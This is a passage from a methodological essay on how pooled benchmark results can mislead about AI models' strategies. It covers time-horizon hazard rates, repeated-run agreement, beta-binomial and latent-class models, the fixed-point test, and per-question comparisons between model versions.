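Li and Li deliberately chose hard problems, which helps explain why the numbers are low in every row, but not why the rows differ, since each model attempted the same problems throughout. Both models did worse when they saw their own failed proof, but not when they saw a bad proof of a different problem. Qwen copied its own failed proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. This is good evidence that the failed proof itself did harm, although it does not show that copying was the cause.

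The evidence is weaker for Qwen than for DeepSeek-Prover. Qwen's loss of 15 problems just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. Most of the loss came from 50 problems where the failed proof was written in an obsolete version of Lean. Showing Qwen the failed proof reduced its success rate on these problems by 26 percentage points. On the other 117, the rate fell by only 1.7 points, but Qwen solved so few of them even without seeing the failed proof that the rate could not have fallen much. The overall loss of nine points is therefore not typical of either group. The error message also helped Qwen mainly on the obsolete proofs, by identifying the outdated syntax.

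Qwen solved five fewer problems when given its failed proof and the error message than when given the instruction alone, but almost the same share of its individual attempts succeeded. Its successes were concentrated on fewer problems, as in the ten-question example.

Seeing a failure can also help. *ReAPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base on AIME 2025, comparing independent attempts with pairs in which the model could see on the second attempt that the first had failed. Both methods got the same total number of attempts. Independent attempts did slightly better when the total was very small, but pairs solved more problems when it was large.

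## Long agent tasks: does the risk of failure fall as work goes on

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a code editor. If some kinds of task are riskier than others, an agent can seem to become more reliable the longer it works, even if its risk of failing stays constant throughout each task. By contrast, when a model repeatedly attempts a mixed set of problems, its later attempts seem to do worse because the problems still unsolved are mostly hard.

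### From success rates to hazards

METR, a research non-profit, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the agent takes. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR averages the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the 228 tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, METR had no usable times, for example because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

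Each agent then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on tasks of length *t*, and *β* sets how steeply *S* falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, its 50% time horizon. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, at 15 minutes.

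This looks like a survival curve, which shows the share of patients still alive, or machine parts still working, after a given time. Statisticians describe such curves by their hazard, the risk of failing in the next stretch of time after succeeding so far. If 50% of runs survive 60 minutes and 45% survive 70, the hazard over those ten minutes is 10%, because a tenth of the runs that survived the first hour then failed.

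But METR records whether an agent completed each task, and each task has only one length. The 50% and the 45% would therefore come from different tasks, not from following the same runs from minute 60 to minute 70.

### A half-life for agents

The simplest survival curve has a constant hazard, which means that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that this curve describes the agents METR tested. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where the half-life *h* is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The formula predicts that the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet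 the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He judged that the curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two.

A constant hazard could also suggest that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Agents would then be poor at recovering from mistakes, since an agent that repaired its errors would survive many of them.

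People seemed to do better than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of those that took 12. Ord gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4% and the gap is larger than he says. He suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the curve may average people of different ability who each have a constant hazard. In a footnote he added that combining tasks with different hazards could have the same effect on an agent's curve.

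### The evidence for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve,

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

where *s* sets the time scale and *k* the shape. The hazard is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1). It is constant if *k* = 1, rises if *k* is above 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.6, for instance, the hazard drops by 24% each time *t* doubles.

The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their *k* was no closer to the human value. Hamilton took this to suggest that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go, and that people are better at it. He wrote that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

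In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. He did not rely on fit alone, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The change makes a large difference to predictions. The table gives success rates for three agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

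| *k* | 6-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 50% | 20% |

The data do not favour the Weibull curve over METR's. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's for another seven, with a slight overall preference for METR's. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) similarly reports that models ranked in much the same order on mathematics problems under an exponential curve as under a logistic one. METR's curve also has a falling hazard whenever *β* is 1 or less. The pooled hazard usually falls under either curve, so the dispute is about what that means for a single task.

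The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the agents attempted tasks from the same suite. If those tasks differ in risk, that alone could push every agent's *k* below 1.

### Two kinds of task, each with a constant hazard

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are fragile, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half are robust, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. Within each task, the agent's risk of failing in the next minute stays constant.

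| Task length | Success on fragile tasks | Success on robust tasks | Pooled success | Apparent risk in the next 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.3% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 99.3% | 74.7% | 17.2% |
| 20 minutes | 25% | 98.6% | 61.8% | 10.7% |
| 100 minutes | 0.1% | 93.3% | 46.7% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 minutes | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0.7% |

If every task had the same constant hazard, a success rate of 74.7% at 10 minutes would imply 5.4% at 100 minutes and almost zero at 1,000. The pooled rates are far higher, and the apparent hazard falls to a small fraction of its starting value. Fragile tasks account for a third of the successes at 10 minutes but almost none at 100, so the pooled hazard ends up as the hazard of robust tasks alone.

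A Weibull curve through the pooled rates at 10 and 1,000 minutes has *k* = 0.34, slightly below the value Hamilton found for people. This agent never recovers from an error, but a researcher could conclude from the curve that it is excellent at recovering.

### Why one curve fits many hazards

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this problem affects METR's curve in general. The argument uses a frailty model, in which each task has its own multiplier *z* on the hazard. An agent's chance of completing a task of length *t* is

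*p* = e^(−*z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

and *k* now describes the hazard within a single task.

Take *k* = 1, so that every task has a constant hazard, and set *s* = *h*. Suppose *z* follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which means many tasks with low hazards and a few with very high ones. The pooled success rate is then

∫ e^(−*z*) e^(−*zt*/*h*) d*z* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*),

with *z* running from zero to infinity. This is exactly METR's curve with *β* = 1. On that curve, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, very close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

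A rising hazard can produce the same curve. If *k* = 2, each task's success rate falls more steeply once the task is long enough, but a wider spread of *z* flattens the average again. Zhao proves that METR's curve with slope *β* can come from any *k* of at least *β*, given the right spread of *z*. It cannot come from a smaller *k*, because averaging over tasks never makes the curve steeper.

With *β* = 0.8, for example, hazards that fall slightly (*k* = 0.8), stay constant (*k* = 1) or rise (*k* = 2) can all produce the same curve. Testing more tasks would not distinguish them, because the curves match at every length. A Weibull fit of 0.6 shows only that the *k* within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with hazards that were constant within each task but varied between tasks, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.532.

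### What a second run adds

Repeated runs can separate these cases, because two runs on the same task share its *z*. If the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is

*p*² = e^(−2*z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*) = e^(−*z*(2^(1/*k*)*t*/*s*)^*k*).

The expression on the right is the chance that one run succeeds on a task with the same *z* that is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. This holds for every *z*, so it also holds for the average. Writing *m*₂(*t*) for the pooled chance that both runs succeed,

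*m*₂(*t*) = *S*(2^(1/*k*)*t*).

A researcher can therefore ask how much longer tasks must be for the success rate of one run to fall to the rate at which two runs both succeed at the original length. This stretch factor is 2 if the hazard within tasks is constant, 1.41 if *k* = 2, and 4 if *k* = 0.5.

In the example with fragile and robust tasks, two runs both succeed on 25% of the fragile 10-minute tasks and 98.6% of the robust ones, an average of 61.8%. Single runs have the same success rate on 20-minute tasks, so the stretch factor is 2, as it should be. If all 10-minute tasks had been equally risky, with a hazard that really fell, both runs would have succeeded on 0.747², or 55.7%, of them. Single runs have that success rate on tasks of about 29 minutes, so the stretch factor would have been 2.9.

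Zhao also shows that the direction of the test does not depend on the Weibull form. If the average hazard up to time *t* never rises as *t* grows, the stretch factor is at least 2 at every length, so a factor below 2 is evidence against a hazard that is constant or falling throughout.

### What METR's repeated runs show

A model's runs on the same task have the same outcome much more often than METR's curve would predict. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were all successes or all failures. If the curve gave every task's true success rate and runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Most tasks are therefore either reliably easy or reliably hard for a given model, and the time a human needs for a task doesn't fully predict which.

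Such agreement points to a rising hazard. With a constant hazard, a task's success rate falls from 90% to 10% as its length increases 22-fold, so many tasks should have intermediate success rates unless their half-lives vary enormously. That much variation would make the pooled curve very flat. If *k* = 2, the same drop takes less than a fivefold increase in length, so fewer tasks have intermediate success rates and the pooled curve can remain fairly steep.

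Zhao applied the method to METR's two public sets of runs. The older suite, Time Horizon 1.0, has 170 tasks and the newer one, 1.1, has 228, but they are not independent tests because they share 155 tasks. For each agent, Zhao fitted METR's curve to the success rates and estimated 1/*k* from how often pairs of runs both succeeded. For GPT-5 in the newer suite, the estimate corresponds to a stretch factor of 1.38, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.69. This means GPT-5 would succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task about as often as it would succeed in one run of an 83-minute task, whereas under a constant hazard the longer task would have to be 120 minutes.

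No agent's interval was entirely above 2 in either suite, so these data show no sign of the hazard falling within tasks. Zhao notes that failing to detect a falling hazard is not evidence against one. The evidence for a rising hazard comes from the leading agents, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many of them had an interval entirely below 2.

| Runs and tasks used | Older suite | Newer suite |
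|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches of runs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to 240 minutes | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with times measured from people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | – | 0 of 6 |

The last two rows weaken the case considerably. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, which explains some of the change, but the estimates moved too. Across all agents in the newer suite, the median stretch factor was about 1.58 with every task included, 1.72 with measured times only and 1.97 with estimated times only. Pooling the two kinds of task gave a lower figure than either kind gave alone. The three medians cover somewhat different sets of agents, so they are not strictly comparable, but part of the apparent rise in hazard may itself be a result of pooling.

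Another analysis of the same runs gave similar overall figures. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría compared the ordinary 50% horizon with the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. The ordinary horizon was 2.33 times as long in one suite and 2.39 times as long in the other. Constant hazards would give a factor of 4. Merlet Echavarría treated the result as a measure of reliability and did not examine how the hazard changes within a task.

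### Three assumptions behind the formula

The formula first requires independent runs. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, they agree for reasons unrelated to the task, and the stretch factor comes out too low. Zhao checked for this by comparing agreement within batches to agreement between batches run at least an hour apart. Runs in the same batch did not agree noticeably more, but the check was weak. In simulations with an extra correlation of 0.1 within batches, it detected the problem only 5–13% of the time. However, raising any leading agent's estimate to 2 would require a leftover correlation of at least 0.26 in the newer suite and 0.57 in the older one.

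The mix of difficulty, *z*, must also be the same at every length. Suppose the share of fragile tasks in the earlier example rises steadily from 50% at 10 minutes to 75% at 20. Two runs still both succeed on 61.8% of 10-minute tasks, but single runs now fall to that rate at about 14 minutes. The stretch factor is 1.4, which the formula converts to a *k* of about 2, although no task has a rising hazard. Hamilton had already warned that task length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data. Choosing which tasks to rerun can cause the same problem, for instance if an evaluator reruns hard long tasks more often than others.

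Finally, reading the scores as a survival curve requires a long task to behave like a longer stretch of a short one. No analysis of METR's runs can check this, since each task has only one length. Nguyen and Fithian's results give some reason to doubt it. They let difficulty vary more flexibly with the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. On a survival curve, this would mean that agents run almost no risk of failing between the second minute and the thirtieth. It seems more likely that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for agents as its 2-minute ones.

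Without this third assumption, a *k* above 1 means only that a task's chance of failure grows faster than proportionally with human time. This could happen because errors build up during the work or because longer tasks pose harder problems from the start. Zhao accepts both readings. The estimator also relies on the assumption that the pooled success rates follow METR's curve, and a version without that assumption gave intervals too wide to be useful.

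### Varying the length of one task

Researchers can avoid the third assumption by making the same task longer. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked five models to repeat one simple operation many times, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The models could not use tools. On all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster with length than it would at a constant error rate. The Weibull form fitted best on 14 of them, this time with an exponent above 1.

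Mixed difficulty can't explain this result, because it can only flatten the pooled curve. But longer strings may make every step harder, including the first, so the curve doesn't show that the error rate rises during an attempt, only that it depends on total length.

An experiment supports the idea that the error rate rises with the length of the task. Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, either in one go or in separate pieces. The length at which it succeeded half the time was about 80 symbols in one go, 136 in two pieces and 155 in three. If the error rate had been constant, splitting the problem would have made no difference.

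Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked at the separate steps of a long task. In each turn, a model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on.

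That fall in accuracy includes runs that have already gone wrong, whereas a hazard counts only runs without an earlier error, so the two are not quite the same. Sinha and colleagues separated them by rewriting the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the risk had risen even for runs with no earlier errors. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this further drop, so agents that reason first may not either.

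Even a per-step hazard can pool different kinds of error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records and asked it to number each record, add two integers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the hazard for the repeated-code check rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. The hazard for the sums stayed roughly level, and the model never got the record number wrong in 8,000 steps. A single success rate for the whole ledger would have combined all three tasks.

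The rise in recognition errors also came partly from the design. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could occur only late in the ledger, and they were harder to recognise. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it wrongly reported new codes as repeats 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first.

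Serval also used another 20 runs to test recovery directly, by adding ten to the record number in one of the model's earlier answers. The model kept counting from the wrong number in every run. When each later message included a reminder of the correct number, the model returned to it within two steps. These runs are direct evidence, which no success curve could have provided, that the model did not recover by itself on this one task.

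These tasks are much simpler than METR's, where an agent can often test its work and repair it. Zhao proposes a similar experiment on realistic tasks, which would stop the same task at several points, run each version repeatedly, and insert errors into some runs. Researchers could then compare the risk in the first and second hours of a task and see how often agents recover from a mistake.

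## What the cases share, and how to test for an artefact

In each case so far, a pooled result seemed to show a strategy but had at least one other explanation. The last column of the table gives the data that best separated the explanations, though in several cases the data left the question partly open.

| Case | What researchers pooled | What the result suggested | What else could produce it | Most revealing data |
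|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's addition | Trials | Children always count up from the larger number | Several methods, one of which dominates the pattern | Each trial's reported method and solution time |
| Learning curves | Learners | Gradual learning | Sudden learning at different times | Curves aligned at each learner's jump |
| Two words at once | Trials | Shared attention | One word processed per trial | Joint results on the same trial |
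| Memory search | People | Everyone searches in parallel | A few people with large effects | Each person's contrast and its standard error |
| Word learning | Learners and words | Tracking of many meanings | Single guesses | Choices and eye movements after an error |
| Latent reasoning | Reasoning steps | Several paths at once | Alternation, or tokens that paths share | Replacing a blend with one token |
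| Training runs | Random seeds | Gradual gains with model size | A changing share of successful runs | The spread of scores across seeds |
| Repeated attempts | Problems | Failures harm later attempts | Hard problems left over | Fresh retries on the same failures |
| Long agent tasks | Tasks | Risk falls during the work | Tasks with different constant risks | Repeated runs on the same task |

### Three different faults

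In some of these cases, the units used different strategies, so the average describes a mixture. Siegler's children are one example, and Smith and Little describe another from research on decisions. When people choose between options that differ in several respects, the other options on offer influence them in at least three known ways, and psychologists had tried to model these effects together. Liew and colleagues found that the effects occurred together in the aggregate but not in any one person. Analysing the units separately avoids this error.

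In other cases, one strategy is applied to items of different difficulty. A model that makes independent attempts at easy and hard problems seems to get worse with every retry, and an agent with a constant risk on each task seems to get safer as it works. A single agent can produce the whole pattern, so analysing each agent separately does not help. The researcher has to compare results on the same item.

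A measure can also fail to distinguish between strategies when all the data come from one person. Sternberg's straight line would look the same whether that person searched sequentially or in parallel with limited capacity. Ashby's *On Using the Fixed-Point Property of Binary Mixtures to Discriminate Among Models* discusses a similar problem in recognition memory, where people say whether they have seen an item before. Some theories assume a single process and others a mixture of two kinds of response, but both predict similar ROC curves, which plot how often people recognise old items against how often they mistake new items for old ones. Testing one person for longer would make the curve more precise but wouldn't show which kind of theory is right, so the researcher needs a different measure.

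It therefore makes sense to check the measure first. If one agent would get the same score under both strategies, breaking the data down by person, item or run won't distinguish them. The faults can also occur together. For example, shared tokens and averaging over steps could both have inflated Deng and colleagues' count of reasoning paths.

### A procedure for testing a claim about strategy

1. State what each strategy predicts for a single person, item or run. In the test on forming questions, one rule predicted a score of 100% and the other predicted 0%, so each network's own score was informative.
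2. Keep the result of every run on every item, including runs that crashed.
3. Run the same agent on the same item several times, independently.
4. Calculate the diagnostic for each unit before averaging.
5. Examine joint results within one agent and one level of difficulty, since shared difficulty can reverse the sign of a covariance.
6. Fit a model with one strategy and a model with a mixture, and compare how well they predict data that neither was fitted to. The one-strategy model should allow items to differ in difficulty, or the mixture will win for the wrong reason.
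7. Change the suspected mechanism and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

Evaluators often publish too little for anyone else to follow this procedure. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmark-level scores are not enough to show whether a gain reflects reasoning, faulty questions or test material that leaked into the training data. They have started OpenEval, a public repository of item-level results.

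The order of calculation in step 4 matters because squaring a pooled success rate understates how often two runs on the same task both succeed, unless every task is equally hard. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on underspecified tasks, avoids this error. It calculates consistency from three runs for each combination of task, model, condition and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), then averages the results.

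The last step is necessary because even a mixture model that predicts well shows only that the results fall into groups, not what the agents in each group were doing. Wu and colleagues could say more about Soft Thinking because they changed the language model's input directly.

### How often five runs agree

Suppose a model scores 50% on a test. If every item has *p* = 0.5, five runs on an item all have the same outcome with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%. If the model instead always solves half of the items and never solves the rest, the five runs always agree. The evaluator has to compare the agreement rate with the score, because five runs would also agree 59% of the time if every item had *p* = 0.9.

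Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models the same 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. GPT-4.1, for example, passed 59.6% of its runs. If it had a 59.6% chance of passing each run on every problem, its five runs would agree on only 8.6% of the problems. It actually passed all five runs on 47.5% of them and failed all five on many others. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes answers less varied, so each model's runs might agree less often under the settings that researchers usually choose for pass@k.

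Such agreement limits how much repeated runs can improve the overall score. Let *σ*² be the variance of *p* across problems and *μ* the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single run. With *N* problems and *R* runs on each, the variance of the score is

(*σ*² + *μ*/*R*) / *N*.

More runs reduce only the second term. For the median model, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%.

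The formula also shows why evaluators should not treat all 495 runs as independent. Doing so made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting scores on new problems, because five runs on one problem give much less information than one run on each of five problems. For scores on these 99 problems alone, the interval was about twice as wide as it should have been, because differences in difficulty are then not a source of error. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best reason to repeat runs on this benchmark was to estimate *σ*² and *μ*. Two or three runs per problem gave a rough estimate.

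### Overdispersion and the beta-binomial model

Statisticians call results overdispersed when runs on the same item agree more often than they would if every item had the same success rate. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes the general structure, in which each item has its own success probability *p*, drawn from some distribution, and each run succeeds with that probability. The beta-binomial model uses a beta distribution with two positive parameters, *α* and *β*. The average success rate is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and the correlation between two runs on the same item is 1/(*α* + *β* + 1). If *α* and *β* are large, all items are about equally hard. If both are close to zero, the runs on nearly every item either all succeed or all fail.

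The probability that *n* runs on an item all succeed is

*α*/(*α* + *β*) × (*α* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1) × … × (*α* + *n* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *n* − 1).

Each factor is the chance of another success given the successes so far. This chance rises with each success because items that have already passed several runs are mostly easy ones. The reverse happens after failures. For GPT-4.1, Zhou and colleagues estimated *α* = 0.17 and *β* = 0.11. With these values, the formula predicts that the model will pass all five runs on just under 50% of the problems, close to the actual 47.5%. If every problem had the same success rate of 59.6%, the predicted share would be 7.5%.

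That comparison tests the beta-binomial model on the data it was fitted to. When Zhou and colleagues fitted it to half of the problems and predicted the share of the other half that a model would pass five times, the average error was 7.9 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points for assuming that the two halves would have the same share. The beta-binomial model can describe a whole curve with two numbers, but it predicted this result no better than that assumption did.

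Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, added overdispersion to a Rasch model. In a Rasch model, each agent has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *b*, and

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *b*.

Adding a parameter for overdispersion made the model fit much better on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The agents' ranking barely changed (the correlation between the two versions was at least 0.995), but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which matters most for agents with similar scores. Since the Rasch model already allows for tasks that are hard for everyone, the remaining overdispersion must have another source. Some tasks may suit one agent better than another, perhaps because the agents use different strategies, or several runs may have failed together for an outside reason, but a single parameter cannot distinguish between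 these explanations.

*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, made the same comparison by estimating how well each statistical model predicts results left out of the fit. Each model's score was the sum of the log probabilities it assigned to those results. The beta-binomial version scored 155 higher, with a standard error of 21. Letting some flaws separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others did not improve the predictions.

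*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026), which applies the beta-binomial model to MMLU, notes that the usual statistical guarantees require independent observations, a correctly specified model, and values of *α* and *β* that are not at the edge of their range. Zhou and colleagues estimated values close to that edge, with *α* as low as 0.01 for one language model, and warn that small changes in the data can then have a large effect on the fit.

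For questions about strategy, the main weakness is that a beta distribution can have peaks at 0 and 1 but cannot have two peaks in between. If one strategy succeeds 30% of the time and another 80%, the best-fitting beta distribution will not show a separate peak for each.

### Latent classes

A latent-class model assumes that each unit belongs to one of a few hidden groups. With two groups, the probability of *s* successes in *n* runs on an item is

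(*n* choose *s*) × [*w* *p*₁^*s*(1 − *p*₁)^(*n*−*s*) + (1 − *w*) *p*₂^*s*(1 − *p*₂)^(*n*−*s*)],

where *w* is the size of the first group. The usual fitting method starts with guesses for *w*, *p*₁ and *p*₂, calculates how likely each item is to belong to each group, uses those probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats until they settle. With three unknowns, it needs at least three runs per item.

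Three runs per item are enough to fit two groups to the results, but may be too few to show that the groups exist. Suppose one test has items with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, while another has equal numbers of two kinds of item, with success rates of about 21% and 79%. The table shows how often all runs on an item succeed in each test.

| Runs per item | Rates spread evenly | Two groups |
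|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |

With up to three runs, the two tests produce the same results. With five runs, a benchmark of 99 problems would be far too small to reveal the difference. The dip test has the same limitation, because two peaks are visible only if each item's success rate has been measured precisely.

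An ordinary latent-class model also assumes that runs are independent within each group. If some items in a group are harder than others, the model may need extra groups that correspond to no real division. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) addresses this by combining a latent-class model with a beta-binomial one. The hidden group is an item's true category, and the beta-binomial part allows a language model's repeated judgements of the item to be correlated. The combined model can be hard to fit, and of 182 fits, 14 succeeded only after a longer calculation and one never succeeded.

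Even well-separated groups may consist of easy and hard items that the agent handles the same way. To interpret the groups as strategies, a researcher needs to have predicted what else should differ between them, such as error types or response times.

### The fixed-point test

The fixed-point test uses a whole distribution, usually of response times, and requires no theory of how either strategy works. Van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn (2014) explain the test and provide software for it in *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks*. Suppose people sometimes use a fast strategy and sometimes a slow one. The invented figures below show the share of responses in each time band.

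| Response time | Fast strategy | Slow strategy | 80% fast | 50% fast | 20% fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 ms | 50% | 10% | 42% | 30% | 18% |
| 500–700 ms | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 700–900 ms | 15% | 40% | 20% | 27.5% | 35% |
| Over 900 ms | 5% | 20% | 8% | 12.5% | 17% |

Under both strategies, 30% of responses fall between 500 and 700 ms, so the same is true of every mixture of them. In general, if *f* and *g* are the two strategies' distributions and *w* is the share of fast responses, the mixture is *wf* + (1 − *w*)*g*. Wherever *f* equals *g*, the mixture has the same value for every *w*, so all the mixture curves cross there.

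If a single process merely slows down, its curves do not all cross at the same point. For three bell curves of equal width, centred on 500, 600 and 700 ms, the first and second cross at 550 ms, the first and third at 600 ms, and the second and third at 650 ms.

The experimenter therefore needs at least three conditions that should change how often people use each strategy. For each person, they draw a smooth curve of the distribution of response times in each condition, find where each pair of curves crosses, and test whether the crossing points agree. With this test, researchers have found evidence of mixtures when people switch between tasks, and evidence against them when people trade accuracy for speed.

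*Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* (van Maanen, Couto and Lebreton, 2016) describes three situations in which the test can mislead. If the conditions barely affect response times, the crossing points will not differ detectably, which looks like support for a mixture. If the two strategies take very different times, the combined distribution of response times has two humps, and the crossing point between them is hard to locate. If a condition also changes the strategies themselves, for example because time pressure speeds up even careful answers, the fixed point can disappear although people use two strategies. A third strategy would usually remove it as well. A fixed point does not prove there is a mixture, although van Maanen and colleagues consider a coincidental one extremely unlikely.

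The test performed poorly on realistic data. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, used 44 people's choices between lotteries. In some blocks people had to calculate which lottery had the higher expected value, and in others they chose the one they preferred, which took about 0.7 seconds less. Couto and colleagues then combined trials from both kinds of block into sets of three artificial conditions. In some sets, the proportion of each kind of trial differed between conditions. In others, every condition contained equal numbers of both kinds, taken from the beginning, middle or end of the session so that response times still differed.

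Given one set of each type, the test would have ranked the two correctly at most 64% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When the changes in proportion coincided with people speeding up over the session, the test did no better than guessing. Researchers who use it should therefore spread the conditions evenly over the session and treat a positive result as modest evidence.

### Two versions of a model, question by question

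Comparing two versions of a model raises the same problem, because a small change in the average can hide large changes on individual items. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested this with 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Four small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answered every question ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

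Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it is the change in a patient's score divided by the standard error of the difference. A value above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli treated each question as a patient and excluded questions that the models always got right or always got wrong, since these left no room to detect a change. Of the 952 questions that remained for Llama, the new version did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. Of the 652 that remained for Qwen, it did reliably better on 47% and reliably worse on 39%.

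These percentages probably overstate how much changed. Cacioli calculated one standard error for each pair of models from all 2,000 questions. Most questions had the same result every time, so including them made the standard error too small for the questions that did vary. The resulting threshold is itself an aggregation artefact, and it counted a difference of two correct answers out of ten as reliable. But if both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores out of ten will differ by at least two about half the time.

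Cacioli also compared the counts with what chance would produce, but the reported figures suggest that this check shuffled the version labels of whole questions. For Qwen, 560 questions counted as changed, and Cacioli reports a threshold of 299 improvements. If the direction of each change were random, about 5% of shuffles would exceed that threshold. Such a shuffle can reverse the direction of a change but keeps its size, so it cannot show how many of the changes were noise. The Llama counts are also inconsistent, because the percentages above imply 591 changed questions but the total given elsewhere is 426.

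The largest shifts are still convincing evidence of change. Even on the smaller count, about 300 Llama questions shifted by at least four answers out of ten. Chance would produce a shift that large on at most 12% of unchanged questions, or about 110 of the 952, so at least 190 probably did change. Since the overall score rose by only the equivalent of 32 questions, many of the changes must have been for the worse. Llama did worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen did worse in law and better in the other three subjects.

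Scores mostly rose on questions that were hard for the old version and mostly fell on those that were easy for it. Part of this pattern is unavoidable. The score can't fall on a question that the old version never answered correctly, and a score that was low because of bad luck will tend to rise the next time.

Cacioli also checked the more usual method of taking one answer per question with randomness turned off. For Llama, this method missed 42% of the questions classified as changed based on the ten answers. Of the questions it flagged, 25% had not changed reliably.

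### Why changed answers need not mean a changed strategy

Suppose a question takes ten steps and a model makes a mistake on 5% of steps. It will answer correctly 60% of the time. If a new version uses the same method but makes a mistake on only 2% of steps, it will answer correctly 82% of the time. A new version may also have learned a missing fact or become better at following the answer format. Any of these changes could affect a model's score on particular questions, and even on whole subjects, even if its method stayed the same.

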